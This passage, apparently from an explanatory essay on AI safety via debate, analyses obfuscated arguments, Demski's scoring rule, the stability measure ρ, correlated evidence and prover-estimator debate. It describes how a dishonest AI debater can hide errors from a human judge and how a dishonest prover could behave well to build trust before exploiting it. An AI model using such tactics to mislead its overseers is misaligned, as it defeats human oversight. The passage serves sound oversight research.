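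The judge checks one step, which is always correct in the honest argument and correct 999,999 times in a million in the obfuscated one. If the judge accepts the argument whenever the step is correct, the liar almost always wins. If the judge rejects it whenever Bob alleges a hidden mistake, an honest Alice always loses. This is why Barnes calls obfuscation a completeness problem. In a 2025 discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that she had never doubted that a protocol could be sound if it ignored every suspicious argument; the difficulty is doing this without also rejecting honest ones.

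Barnes and Christiano looked for signs that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how its author came to believe the conclusion, but an honest one often doesn't either, since an expert may rely on intuitions that have to be spelled out for a lay judge. Length doesn't distinguish them either. When the researchers wrote out parts of some honest arguments about physics, they reached about 30 claims before expanding half of the argument. The two sides' probabilities for the individual claims at the end differed by at most four percentage points, about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest player, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably too much to expect.

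An honest debater could also try to convince the judge that the opponent is using a suspicious type of argument. Barnes and Christiano think this might work for factoring, because the honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality. They therefore don't expect the factoring example to defeat debate in practice. But in physics, an expert's suspicion may come only from having solved many problems and sensing that a certain approach gets messy, which is hard to justify to a lay judge.

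The physics experiments show that these honest players couldn't find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, but better-prepared ones might have. A reader asked whether other experts had tried, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### How common obfuscated arguments might be

In 2025, Barnes gave two reasons why the problem might rarely arise. First, her recipe may not work for arbitrary claims if the debaters' knowledge has even modest structure. A sub-claim that seems equally likely to be true or false in isolation may conflict with other things they know, and the honest debater would then know where to look. Second, honest debaters may usually have a short argument that still holds when one step is wrong. She thought the honest players in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Prover-estimator debate relies on this kind of robustness,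 which its designers call stability.

She found counterexamples to the second hope easy to find, and mentioned one from Christiano about translation. Suppose an AI system has learned to translate between two languages from large amounts of text in each, without ever seeing a translated sentence. It may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns spread over millions of others, and so have no short argument to offer a judge who reads only one of the languages. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* called this kind of case one of the worst, but suspected that a dishonest debater would soon contradict itself even there.

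One of the essay's writers replied that mild obfuscation is probably common. Anyone asked to find the best option can give the best one found so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Bob can usually deal with this by working longer and seeing whether the answer changes. In factoring, however, extra work produces nothing until it produces a factor. The writer hoped to show that such long stretches without progress occur only in problems with additional structure that a protocol could exploit.

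Barnes also suggested designing a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if one existed. For example, mathematicians can quickly judge the lemmas in a proof that a primality test works, so if they find no mistake, this is real evidence that the proof is sound. But searching a few random intervals for a factor of a number and finding none is very weak evidence that the number has no factors.

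Experiments have not settled how often obfuscation occurs. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that competitive university debaters later did better than single advisers at leading judges to the right answer. But Irving wrote in the 2025 discussion that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes favoured using well-trained judges and requiring very high reliability, much like her team's 90% target.

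### Paying a debater to concede

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski tried to make a case for debate that didn't depend on factored cognition, the idea that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into smaller ones. Recursive debate relies on this idea. Demski instead assumed that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it that a person would accept. A defeater can be misleading too, so he assumed that every bad defeater also has a defeater.

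In Demski's game, one player makes a proposal, and then the players take turns responding to each other's latest statement. The debate has some chance of ending after each turn. If the judge thinks a response refutes the previous statement, the responder gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Conceding scores 0. In his example, the first player suggests spending $100 on a kitten. The second objects that the owner might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The second player concedes, and both finish with −1 points.

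The penalty is larger than the reward so that a debater without an honest reply will concede. Suppose the debate ends after each turn with probability p, and an honest opponent can refute any lie. With a reward and penalty of 1, a lie earns 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is positive because the debate sometimes ends before the opponent can reply. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1. If p is 0.1, the lie loses 0.8 points on average, so conceding is better.

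The scores also accumulate, so the incentives are the same late in the debate as at the start. If the judge only names a winner at the end, a player who has told one lie has an incentive to keep defending it. In Demski's game, lost points stay lost, but the best next move is still an honest reply or a concession. A player who makes an early mistake, or takes over someone else's bad position, can return to honest play without an extra penalty.

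An honest debater can lose any number of points if the opponent can always find a convincing lie. Each honest refutation earns 1 point, but the false reply to it takes away 2, so the honest debater loses 100 points over a hundred such exchanges. Conceding stops the losses but leaves the lie unrefuted. If an honest refutation meets a convincing false reply with probability r, it earns about 1 − 2r points on average, so refuting a lie gains points on average only when r is below one half.

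Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the first player could lie and the second, expecting a false reply, would concede straight away. He also argued that the unusual scoring was unnecessary. If honest arguments eventually reach a statement that nobody can convincingly refute, and the debate is long enough to get there, the honest player gets the last word and wins under ordinary zero-sum scoring. If every statement, honest or not, has a convincing refutation, nothing in the game distinguishes truth from lies, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium.

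Demski answered that a liar could avoid reaching such a statement. If asked to justify 2 + 2 = 5, it could claim that 2 + 3 = 6, support that with another false sum, and continue without end. Shah preferred rules that make each player dispute the other's specific claims. If a liar could still draw the debate into its own endless argument, the judge could follow both sides' arguments in parallel with twice the work.

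Demski conceded the main point and added a note to the essay saying that the essay gave little reason to prefer his scoring. He still thought that convincing lies might be harder to find than honest refutations, even if both always exist, and that training might therefore settle on honesty. Shah agreed that one could make such an argument. But Demski said that spelling out these assumptions had made him somewhat less confident in debate, because it would be hard to show that they hold during training.

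## Stability: how far errors in sub-claims can change a conclusion

An obfuscated argument works because one hidden error can overturn a conclusion that rests on thousands of sound steps. Many ordinary arguments are more stable. If 80 out of 99 studies find that a drug works, a few bad studies don't change the conclusion. Prover-estimator debate and the later protocol of Li and colleagues both rely on such stable arguments to protect honest debaters, and both measure stability with a number, ρ.

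### The aggregator and the definition of ρ

When Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, the players need a rule, called the aggregator, that takes a yes-or-no answer to each sub-claim and returns a yes or no for the claim itself. If the aggregator is an AND, the claim holds only when every sub-claim does. If it is a majority vote, the claim holds when more than half of them do.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, everyone agrees on the aggregator before the debate begins. The aggregator must return the correct answer to the claim whenever the answers to the sub-claims are correct. It may reject a split whose validity people can't easily check, and a debater who proposes such a split loses at once. This rules out some correct arguments, but it does little harm if the aggregator accepts most of the plainly valid ones.

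In the July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

If each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then the aggregator's answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

This limits how often each answer is wrong, but not which answers are wrong together. The conclusion therefore has to hold even when the errors always occur in the most damaging combination. The similar limit K in the 2023 protocol applied to a whole computation, whereas ρ applies to one split at a time.

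Suppose Alice claims that a database migration is safe because the backup works and at least two of three test suites are reliable. All four sub-claims are true, but each answer may be wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the conclusion is wrong about 12.5% of the time. An opponent who can choose the combinations does better:

- In 10% of cases, only the answer about the backup is wrong.
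- In another 15%, the answers about two of the test suites are wrong, with each of the three possible pairs taking 5%.

Each suite belongs to two pairs, so the answer about it is wrong exactly 10% of the time, as the rule permits. The conclusion is wrong in 25% of cases, 2.5 times the error rate of any single answer. No other combination makes the conclusion wrong more often, so ρ is 2.5.

### How an opponent exploits a fragile argument

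In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability of Alice's claim and then of each of her sub-claims. Alice picks a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

Suppose an honest Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold. A dishonest Bob says that her conclusion is certainly false. He claims that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one, so he gives each step a 99% probability of being correct. His statements are consistent, and although he is completely wrong about the conclusion, he is only one percentage point off on each step. Alice can therefore expose only that small error, whichever step she picks. If that step rests on 100 further steps, Bob can spread the error again and be off by only a hundredth of a percentage point on each.

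Bob can't do this if Alice's evidence is 99 studies that all support her and the aggregator is a majority vote. To call her conclusion certainly false, he has to say that at least 50 of the studies are wrong. His probabilities must then be off by at least 50/99 on average, so he is off by at least 50 percentage points on at least one study, and Alice can pick that study. The table shows how small Bob can keep his largest error if every level of the argument has the same form.

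| Level | 100 steps that must all hold | Majority vote among 99 studies that all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 100% | 100% |
| One level down | 1% | 50.5% |
| Two levels down | 0.01% | 25.5% |
| Three levels down | 0.0001% | 12.9% |

Alice's reward depends on the size of the error she exposes, so she gains almost nothing by being right if small errors in sub-claims can change her argument's conclusion. An honest Bob doesn't need stability, because he can limit a dishonest opponent's average reward without it.

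### Computing ρ with a linear program

Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that ρ was already known under another name in query complexity, which studies how many entries of an input one must read to determine a function's value. In *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, Kulkarni and Tal (2013) credit Tal and, independently, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan with inventing ρ.

A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all of them are reversed, reverse the conclusion. In the migration example, the backup is a sensitive block by itself, and so is any pair of test suites. To compute the fractional block sensitivity, give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more, and then

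maximise the sum of all w(B), such that for every sub-claim, the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1.

The largest possible sum is the fractional block sensitivity. A weight of 1 on the backup and 1/2 on each pair of suites gives a sum of 2.5, the same as before.

The two quantities are equal because an opponent choosing the worst combination of errors is solving the same problem. If his answers are wrong on exactly the sub-claims in B with probability ε × w(B), then the limit on the weights ensures that each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ε times the sum of the weights. If ε × ρ is greater than 1, he can't use the weights this way, but the stability condition holds automatically because no probability exceeds 1.

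Every linear program of this kind has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a weight t(i) on each sub-claim i:

minimise the sum of all t(i), such that the sub-claims in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as packing and hitting. The maximisation puts as much total weight on blocks as the sub-claims allow, and the minimisation puts as little total weight as possible on the sub-claims while still hitting every block. For the migration, a weight of 1 on the backup and 1/2 on each suite also adds up to 2.5. Since no packing can exceed any valid hitting weight, the matching totals prove that 2.5 is the exact value.

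The dual also shows where to look for a hidden error. Dividing its weights by 2.5 gives a 40% chance of checking the backup and a 20% chance of checking each suite. If any set of errors overturns the conclusion, a sub-claim chosen this way is one of the wrong ones with probability at least 40%, which is 1/ρ. Li and colleagues build their protocol on this fact.

Kulkarni and Tal also give bounds that make ρ easy to estimate without solving for it. It is at least the number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks one can find, and at most the size of the smallest certificate, a set of sub-claims whose answers settle the conclusion whatever the other answers are. In the migration example, there are two such blocks (the backup and one pair of suites), and the backup plus two suites form a certificate of three, so ρ lies between 2 and 3. Alice can use the upper bound when planning her argument. If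 three of her sub-claims are enough to settle the conclusion, adding fifty more can't push ρ above 3.

### Counterexamples, majorities and chains of steps

For a majority vote with an odd number n of sub-claims, of which k support the conclusion, an opponent has to reverse m = k − (n − 1)/2 of the supporting answers. He can spread these errors evenly over all k supporters, which gives ρ = k/m. With 99 papers, the values are:

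| Papers in favour | Errors needed to reverse the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.58 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 |
| 52 | 3 | 17.3 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

Li and colleagues give the value for a two-thirds majority as 4, the limit for a large number of papers. For the conclusion to be false, one sixth of all the papers would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of those in favour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach the same number with an example about drug studies. With 66 papers in favour, checking three of them at random has about a 59% chance of finding at least one error if the conclusion is false. With 50 in favour, a single bad paper could make the conclusion false, and the only sure way to find it is to check all 50.

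In the 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared stability to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time and see whether the overall result changes. Passing that test is a weaker condition than having a small ρ. A result with 52 of 99 papers in favour would pass, because dropping one of the 52 still leaves a majority of 51 out of 98, but its ρ is above 17. Three errors are enough to reverse the result, and an opponent can vary which papers are wrong so that each is wrong less than 6% of the time.

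For an AND of n true sub-claims, ρ is n, because each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself. This is the largest value any aggregator with n inputs can have. For an AND that one false sub-claim refutes, ρ is 1. Making the AND true requires reversing the answer to that sub-claim, so every sensitive block contains it. ρ is at least 1 whenever some change in the answers could alter the conclusion, because an opponent can be wrong about an entire sensitive block at once with probability ε.

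A counterexample is therefore the most stable kind of argument, and a long chain of steps is the least stable. Alice's ρ is 1 if she argues that a program is faulty because one of its 1,000 functions returns the wrong value, but 1,000 if she argues that the program works because all 1,000 functions are correct. Even if an honest debater is equally right and equally sure in both cases, she is far better protected in the first. The false argument that 524,288,572,861 is prime was also a chain, and its ρ of 10 at each of six levels explains Bob's one-in-a-million chance.

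Kulkarni and Tal state that when the sub-claims of one function are functions of further sub-claims, the fractional block sensitivity of the whole is at most the product of the two functions' values. For chains of steps it equals the product, so Alice can't make a chain stable by arranging it differently. For example, a proof with 1,024 steps can be treated as an AND of two halves, each half as an AND of two quarters, and so on for ten levels. At each level ρ is only 2, but for the whole proof it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the same as for a single AND of all the steps.

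A unanimous majority among 99 sub-claims also has a ρ of about 2, but multiplying ρ across levels is much less harmful there. Five levels lead to about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, while 1.98⁵ is about 30. A ρ well below the number of sub-claims helps an honest debater. The chain has only two branches at each level, so a ρ of 2 gives no such benefit.

Chen and colleagues found that a single prover is enough when wrong answers to a small share of the sub-claims can never change the conclusion. Li and colleagues also connect this condition to ρ, which is then at most about one divided by that share. For example, if errors in 5% of an argument's sub-claims can never change its conclusion, its ρ is at most about 20, however many sub-claims it has.

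### Building stability from independent evidence

In the June 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a general way to produce stable arguments. Their definition of stability was stricter then. It fixed one ε and required ρ to be below 1, so that errors of that size would shrink at every level, and their main theorem required them to shrink by half. It also measured errors differently, limiting how wrong Bob could be about each sub-claim given any answers to the earlier ones. The 2026 revision replaced this definition while correcting an error in the proof.

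The construction adapts a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits out of unreliable components. It turns a long argument into a stable one as follows:

1. Write the check of the full argument as layers of ANDs. The lowest layer checks individual steps, and each higher layer combines groups of results from the layer below.
2. For each question that the check puts to a person, find s other questions that bear on the same fact.
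3. Compute every input to an AND several times, each time from fresh evidence, and pass on only the majority answer.

A problem is s-supported if the second step is always possible. The answer to each supporting question must match the truth with probability very close to 1, whatever the answers to the other questions are. Each fact therefore needs s reliable, independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose an AND has ten inputs and each is independently wrong 1.5% of the time. The AND is then wrong about 14% of the time, so the argument is unstable. It becomes very stable if a majority of five independent copies decides each input, because each input is then wrong only about once in 30,000 times and the AND at most about once in 3,000.

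This takes a lot of evidence, because every copy at one level needs its own copies at the level below. With five copies per level and five levels, each original question needs 5⁵, or 3,125, independent pieces of evidence. In the theorem, too, the amount of evidence grows exponentially with the depth of the debate. An accuracy of 2/3 per piece would also be enough, but Alice would then need even more pieces.

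Some kinds of work provide a lot of evidence. In code review, for example, Alice can write many tests. Even if no single test convinces Bob, he has to accept that they are unlikely to all be misleading. For many other questions, nobody knows whether enough evidence exists. Brown-Cohen and Irving list this as an open empirical problem, along with the theoretical question of whether something weaker than independence would be enough.

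Independence also matters for safety. Before the construction, the only risk from an unstable argument was that an honest Alice would lose a debate she deserved to win. After it, the debaters argue about whether most of the evidence supports the claim, which has the same answer as the original question only if the evidence meets the theorem's assumptions. A judge can't check this by asking more questions of the same kind, because the judge can't tell from the answers why they agree. Brown-Cohen and Irving doubt even the simple case, and ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could accurately say whether they are independent.

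### When all the evidence shares a flaw

An August 2026 forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what happens to the majority votes if the pieces of evidence aren't independent. Suppose each piece is wrong 1% of the time. With five independent pieces, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 times, and with 99 pieces practically never. Suppose instead that all the pieces rely on one hidden assumption, which is false 1% of the time. Each piece is still wrong 1% of the time, so checking individual pieces reveals nothing unusual. But the pieces are all wrong together, so the majority is also wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces there are.

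Weaker correlations between the pieces' errors also limit how much extra evidence can help. If the errors of any two pieces have correlation r, the average of n pieces is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. When r is 0.01, a hundred pieces are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, a thousand to 91 and ten thousand to 99, and the equivalent number stays below 100 however many pieces are added.

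For a majority vote, that cap makes the problem look milder than it is. A hundred truly independent votes with an error rate of 1% would produce a wrong majority less than once in 10⁷⁰ times. The note also derives the worst failure rate that is compatible with a given error rate and correlation, using Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average. Write p for the error rate of each piece. With a large amount of evidence, the majority can be wrong with probability up to

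r p(1 − p) / (r p(1 − p) + (1/2 − p)²).

For an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.01, this is about 1 in 2,400. The average error varies as little as it would with 100 independent votes, but in rare cases just over half of the evidence can fail together and make the majority vote wrong.

The prover chooses the evidence, so a dishonest prover can also choose what the pieces of evidence have in common, and the checker doesn't know where to look. If one AI system, or a family of similar ones, produces all the evidence in a debate, many different sub-claims may depend on the same hidden assumption. As a partial defence, the note suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and refusing to trust a vote when the formula gives too high a failure rate. A dishonest prover could defeat this by behaving well until it had built up a good record.

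The note's author doesn't work on debate and posted the argument partly because no debate researcher had checked it. The author accepts that the 2025 theorem is correct under its assumptions, and says that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already named the underlying problem. The note contributes the explicit example and the proof that it is close to the worst case.

The 2026 definition of stability removes part of this problem because it already lets errors occur together. Suppose Bob gives probabilities for 99 sub-claims that all support Alice, and claims a 1% chance that all of them are false for a common reason. He is then wrong by one percentage point about each sub-claim and by one point about the conclusion. If he instead claims a 1.98% chance that a random group of exactly 50 is false, he is still wrong by one point about each sub-claim, but by 1.98 points about the conclusion. When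 all the sub-claims support the same side, a majority vote therefore at most doubles the error, however closely the errors are linked.

Redundancy also stops helping. In the 2025 construction, extra votes reduced the error as far as Alice liked. Under the 2026 definition, ρ is 1 for a single piece of evidence, 1.5 for three that agree, 1.67 for five and 1.98 for 99. Adding votes makes things slightly worse because it gives an opponent more combinations of errors to choose from. The remaining reason to use many pieces of evidence is that a clear majority of them often settles a claim, which one piece rarely does.

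Stability doesn't protect against misleading evidence. Suppose 99 studies report that a drug works, but all of them used the same faulty blood test. If each of Alice's sub-claims says only that a certain study reported an effect, then every sub-claim is true, the majority vote is unanimous and ρ is 1.98, but the drug doesn't work. Bob has no false sub-claim to attack. The fault is in Alice's split, which breaks the rule that correct answers to the sub-claims must give a correct answer to the claim.

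The wording of the sub-claims can affect the outcome. In the example of Li and colleagues, each sub-claim is that a paper is correct and supports the conclusion, so the faulty blood test makes all 99 sub-claims false. Bob can then win by picking any of them, as long as the debate about that paper eventually gets to the blood test. This works only if the debaters can recognise the flaw or a judge can see it at the end. If everyone trusts the blood test, the debate will end in favour of the drug.

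*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the independence of evidence as a research problem. It warns that human judges are a likely source of shared errors, because their biases tend to be consistent over time and across people. Asking more people the same question therefore doesn't provide independent votes. Its open questions include which topics have enough independent evidence, and whether checking for independence works differently for experimental data than for abstract arguments in mathematics or philosophy.

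The agenda also raises the possibility that debaters could settle questions about independence in a further debate. According to the forum note, this risks infinite regress, because the further debate would also need independent evidence. UK AISI hopes that special methods can deal with this kind of question efficiently, even if they would be inefficient for others.

### Arguments in which every step has to hold

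In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that the 2025 definition was very strong because it required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in its parts. This excluded every argument in which errors can add up, including any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. She concluded that the protocol didn't solve the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce the problem, and that it shouldn't change anyone's view very much on whether obfuscated arguments are an obstacle for recursive debate.

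The 2026 definition doesn't exclude such arguments outright, since an AND of n steps has a ρ of n. But a form of the objection still stands, because the values multiply. Debating a chain of 1,000 necessary steps takes about as much work as checking all 1,000, so recursion saves no work. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

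Barnes also pointed out that stability and compactness trade off against each other. In her view, the important factor is how quickly the judge gains evidence about which debater is lying as the debate moves down the tree. A short argument can be more useful than an enormous one even if it is less stable. The quantity ρ^d captures much of this. It is 9 for an argument with three necessary steps at each of two levels, which is easily manageable, but about a million for one with two-thirds majorities at each of ten levels.

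Irving replied that the honest prover must also be able to answer its own sub-claims correctly, a third requirement that the papers call A-provability. Without it, a mathematical trick would make stability easy to get. One can rewrite a long chain of steps as a polynomial over a finite number system so that a single wrong step changes almost all of the polynomial's values. Each value is then a separate piece of evidence about the whole chain, and checking a few at random would expose a lie. But both debaters may be unable to compute those values, in which case an honest Alice would be making claims she couldn't back up.

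For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs that a program such as Lean can check. A proof is the clearest case of an argument in which every step has to hold, and a proof checker can check them all without any debate. People then only have to judge whether the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, which takes a much shorter argument. Formal proofs could also help with software that has a formal specification. They don't help with long chains of reasoning in law, history or medicine, where no program can check the steps.

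Mathematics also contains questions that a proof checker can't settle. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposed using questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters can see the book, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a correct proof that isn't the one in the book. An honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like. He chose these questions because they resemble requests for research advice, a task people would like to supervise with debate.

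Even an argument with plenty of evidence usually contains a step on which the whole conclusion depends. In its agenda, UK AISI gives the example of working out what a question means before gathering evidence for an answer. If the debaters misread the question, more evidence won't correct the conclusion. The 2025 theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows how to carry out these unstable steps, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It asks researchers to prove that a weaker form of stability is enough for preventing only deliberate mistakes, because an accidental misreading is likely to do less damage than one a liar has chosen for its effect.

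A single critical step is much less of a problem under the 2026 definition than under the one UK AISI had in mind. If Alice's claim requires both a correct reading of the question and a majority among 99 studies that all agree, the reading adds 1 to the studies' ρ of 1.98, for a total of 2.98. The backup in the migration example likewise added 1 to the three test suites' ρ of 1.5. Ten such steps at one level would raise ρ to about 12, and ten at each of five levels would raise ρ^d from about 30 to about 250,000. An honest debater can therefore rely on a few steps that must not fail, provided that they don't recur at every level and that a judge could eventually settle a dispute about each of them.

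## How scoring protects the honest side in prover-estimator debate

Stability limits the error about Alice's conclusion that can build up from Bob's small errors about sub-claims. To protect an honest Alice, the rules must also give her points for Bob's errors, without letting a dishonest Alice earn points by guessing. Prover-estimator debate does this by scoring Bob's probabilities against each other and, at the end, against a human judgement. This section describes the protocol in the July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

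### The order of play

Alice, the prover, answers the question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw that neither player controls then produces a yes with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she gets a small starting reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). Here d is the number of times the debate will split a claim, and ρ is the stability limit set in advance.

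Each round then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low or too high.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. These cover combinations of answers, so he can say, for example, that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives every sub-claim an answer, and the aggregator turns these answers into a conclusion, 1 for true and 0 for false.
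5. If Alice said "too low", her reward is the conclusion minus Bob's earlier estimate, multiplied by the weight of the round. If she said "too high", it is the negative of that.
6. She picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues on it with Bob's probability for it as the new estimate in dispute.

The first split has weight 1/ρ^d, and each later round has ρ times the weight of the one before. After the last split, a human judges the remaining claim directly. The human's answer replaces the random draw, and this final round has weight 1. Alice's payoff is the sum of her rewards, and Bob's is the negative of hers.

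Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 40%, then gives its sub-claims probabilities that together imply 70%. On average, Alice gains 0.3 times the round's weight if she had said "too low" and loses the same amount if she had said "too high". She has to choose before she sees the new probabilities, so she can expect to gain only if she can predict which way Bob's estimate will move.

Scoring the rounds before the last doesn't require knowing a true answer, because those rounds test only whether Bob's new probabilities agree with his old estimate. A lying Bob can pass all of these tests by moving his error into the sub-claims, but then he still has an error to defend when the human answers.

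The rules also require the evidence for the last claim to come from a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate, much as in cross-examination. Otherwise a dishonest Alice could invent evidence to suit whichever branch the debate had reached, and there would be no single argument against which to judge Bob's probabilities.

### The honest prover's floor

An honest Alice gives the true answer and splits each claim so that it meets the stability limit. She says Bob's estimate is "too low" for every true claim and "too high" for every false one, which is never the wrong direction because a probability lies between 0 and 1. She then continues on the sub-claim where Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth. She must therefore know the true answer to every sub-claim she puts forward, which is the provability condition.

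Write r for 1/ρ, and number the splits downwards from d to 1, so that split k has the weight r^k. Let ε_(d+1) be Bob's error about the original question and ε_k his largest error about any sub-claim in split k. Alice's average rewards are then:

- At the start, r^(d+1) × (1 − ε_(d+1)), because the draw matches the true answer except when Bob's error gets in the way.
- In split k, at least r^k × (ε_(k+1) − ρε_k). Bob's old estimate was wrong by ε_(k+1), and by stability his new probabilities can put the conclusion wrong by at most ρε_k.
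- At the last claim, ε_1, because the human answer exposes whatever error is left.

If Bob is right about everything, Alice gets r^(d+1) and nothing more. The most he can gain by lying is the amount by which his errors push her below that:

r^(d+1)ε_(d+1) + Σ r^k(ρε_k − ε_(k+1)) − ε_1, summed over k = 1 to d.

Since rρ = 1, the term r^kρε_k is the same as r^(k−1)ε_k. Every error except the first therefore appears twice with opposite signs. For example, ε_2 appears as +rε_2 in split 2, where Bob uses it to contradict or shore up his earlier estimate, and as −rε_2 in split 1, where Alice disputes it. All of these pairs cancel, and the sum reduces to

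(r^(d+1) − r^d)ε_(d+1).

This is never positive, because ρ is at least 1 and so r is at most 1. Bob therefore can't gain by lying, and an honest Alice gets at least r^(d+1), or 1/ρ^(d+1). The argument doesn't limit Bob's computing power, so this lower bound holds even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.

The same cancellation protects her partway through the debate. While she plays honestly, her average score so far plus Bob's error on the disputed claim times the weight of the next round never falls below 1/ρ^(d+1). Bob can lower her score only by taking on an error that is worth at least as much to her one round later.

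### Two debates with ρ = 4

Suppose Alice says that a software release works. It has four components with four functions each, and all sixteen functions are correct. The aggregator is an AND of four inputs at both levels, so ρ is 4 and d is 2. The starting reward is 1/64, and the round weights are 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

In the first debate, Bob starts by honestly giving the release a 100% chance of working, so Alice gets her 1/64. He then says that exactly one component is broken and that each is equally likely to be the one. This implies that each component has a 75% chance of working, an error of 1/4, and that the release is certain to fail. Alice said "too low" about an estimate that then fell from 100% to 0, so she loses 1/16, which brings her total to −3/64.

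Alice continues on one of the components. Bob now says there is a 1/4 chance that one of its four functions is broken, which agrees with his 75%, so her average score stays the same. Each function is equally likely to be the broken one, so he has given each a 15/16 chance of being correct. The judge finds that the function Alice picks is correct, so she earns 1/16 and finishes with 1/64.

In the second debate, Bob says from the start that the release certainly doesn't work, and then gives the same probabilities as before.

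| Stage | Weight | Honest at the top: reward | Alice's score | Lies at the top: reward | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 0 | 0 |
| Components | 1/16 | −1/16 | −3/64 | 0 | 0 |
| Functions | 1/4 | 0 | −3/64 | 0 | 0 |
| Human answer | 1 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Bob loses four times as much with the bigger lie, and he can't reduce that loss by choosing when to give up the lie. If he admits at the first split that all four components work, Alice gains 1/16, because his estimate moves by 1 at a weight of 1/16. If he waits for the second split, his estimate moves by 1/4 at a weight of 1/4, so she gains the same amount. The weight grows by the same factor by which stability allows him to shrink his error.

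An honest Alice can be further behind than −3/64 before the last round. If Bob gives all the right probabilities until the second split, and then says that one of the four functions is certainly broken, she drops by 1/4 to −15/64, the lowest her average score can go with these weights. His error on each function is then 1/4, and she recovers the whole drop when the judge answers. Her position looks bad only if you consider the score without the claim still in dispute.

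Even if Alice has told the truth throughout, she can lose the guarantee by continuing on the wrong sub-claim. Suppose Bob gives one component the correct 100% and spreads the alleged fault over the other three. If Alice continues on the correctly estimated component, Bob can be honest for the rest of the debate, and she finishes with −3/64.

The guarantee also fails if Alice's argument is more fragile than the rules allow for. Suppose the release has 100 components with 100 functions each, all correct, but the weights are still set for ρ = 4. Bob can contradict himself at the top level while being off by only one percentage point on each component, then do the same with the functions of the component Alice picks. She loses 1/16 and then almost 1/4, and gains only 0.01 from the judge's answer. She finishes with about −0.28, even though she was honest throughout.

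In the 2025 version, Alice could also say an estimate was about right, which set her reward for that round to zero. This option meant an honest Alice with a fragile argument could always avoid a negative score. A liar could do the same, so the option would give an honest Alice no advantage over a liar.

For stable arguments, the floor is exact, since an honest Bob holds Alice to precisely 1/ρ^(d+1). The table shows how quickly it shrinks as ρ or d grows:

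| | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/2,048 |
| ρ = 4 | 1/64 | 1/4,096 | about 1 in 4 million |
| ρ = 10 | 1/1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 billion |

### How an honest estimator answers a hidden flaw

Under the older rules for recursive debate, Bob had about a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the false claim that 524,288,572,861 is prime, but in prover-estimator debate he doesn't have to find the factor.

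Bob knows that the number is composite, so he gives Alice's claim a probability of 0 and she gets no starting reward. When she offers her ten intervals, he says that exactly one contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely, so he gives each of her claims a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities agree with his first estimate, so she earns nothing in this round either.

Alice now picks an interval and has to say whether the 90% is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she is right nine times out of ten, and each time the estimate is off by 0.1. One time in ten, the interval she picked contains the factor, and the estimate is off by 0.9 in the other direction, so her gains and losses cancel. The same happens at each further level, down to a single number that Bob gives a 99.9999% probability of being harmless. Her payoff averages zero over many numbers of this kind.

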